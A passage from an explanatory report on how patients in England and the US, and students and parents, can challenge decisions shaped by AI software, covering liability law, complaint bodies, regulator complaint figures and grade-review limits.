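Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it is unclear whether software supplied by itself counts as a product under that law. The directive also does little for a patient who complains that the hospital used a sound tool badly. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI and fault-based claims but abandoned it in 2025, so such a patient depends on national negligence law.

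### What can a patient do?

*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of earlier studies, found that patients want to be able to object to an AI system's judgement and get errors corrected. Existing complaint procedures only partly allow them to do this.

In England, a patient can complain to the hospital or surgery and then to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which can recommend an apology, a payment or a change in practice. The process may take months, and a patient who is still ill needs a new decision sooner. Under Martha's Rule, patients in many English hospitals and their families can ask a different clinical team for an urgent review if the patient is getting worse. Other patients can ask for a second opinion but have no legal right to one.

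A patient can ask the doctor to explain the decision and can request a copy of her records, though the records may not show what the software recommended. If the software in effect made the decision, data-protection law may also give her a right to human intervention.

She can also complain to the doctor's regulator, though few people have done so over AI. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the General Medical Council (GMC) received eight such complaints in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026.

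These numbers may be low because AI has harmed few patients, or because patients who do not know that software ranked their referrals cannot complain about it. A complaint about a doctor leaves the tool in use. The GMC requires doctors to report incidents in which a medical device, including software, put someone at risk, and patients can report a device to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme.

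American patients can complain to a state medical board, which can discipline the doctor but usually cannot award compensation. A malpractice claim can bring compensation, but lawyers may not accept a case unless the injury is severe. The American Medical Association thinks patients should be able to ask a licensed clinician for an additional review when AI has influenced their care, but its policy gives them no legal right to one.

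### What can a student do?

A student who disputes an English exam grade can ask for a review of marking, normally through her school. The reviewer sees the original mark and may change it only if there was a marking error, even if she would have given a different mark herself. Suppose a suggestion from software leads an examiner to give 14 when he would otherwise have given 16. If both marks are reasonable, the student keeps the 14. After an appeal to the exam board, Ofqual can check whether the board followed the proper procedures, but it does not re-mark the paper.

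University students in England and Wales can appeal to their university and then complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. The adjudicator cannot overrule academic judgement. If software proposed a mark and the lecturer confirmed it without reading the work, the student could argue that this limit should not apply because nobody exercised academic judgement. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

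Parents who challenge a special-needs plan in England have a much stronger route. A tribunal considers the evidence afresh and can order the council to change the plan, whether an officer or software produced the poor wording. But a child may go without the right support for months before the hearing.

In the United States, federal law lets parents inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. This could help if a wrongly recorded absence had raised a pupil's predicted dropout risk, but parents cannot use it to dispute whether an essay deserved a better grade. A school could give them a fairer way to challenge a grade, without waiting for a new law, by having the essay marked again by a second teacher who has not seen the software's mark or the first teacher's.
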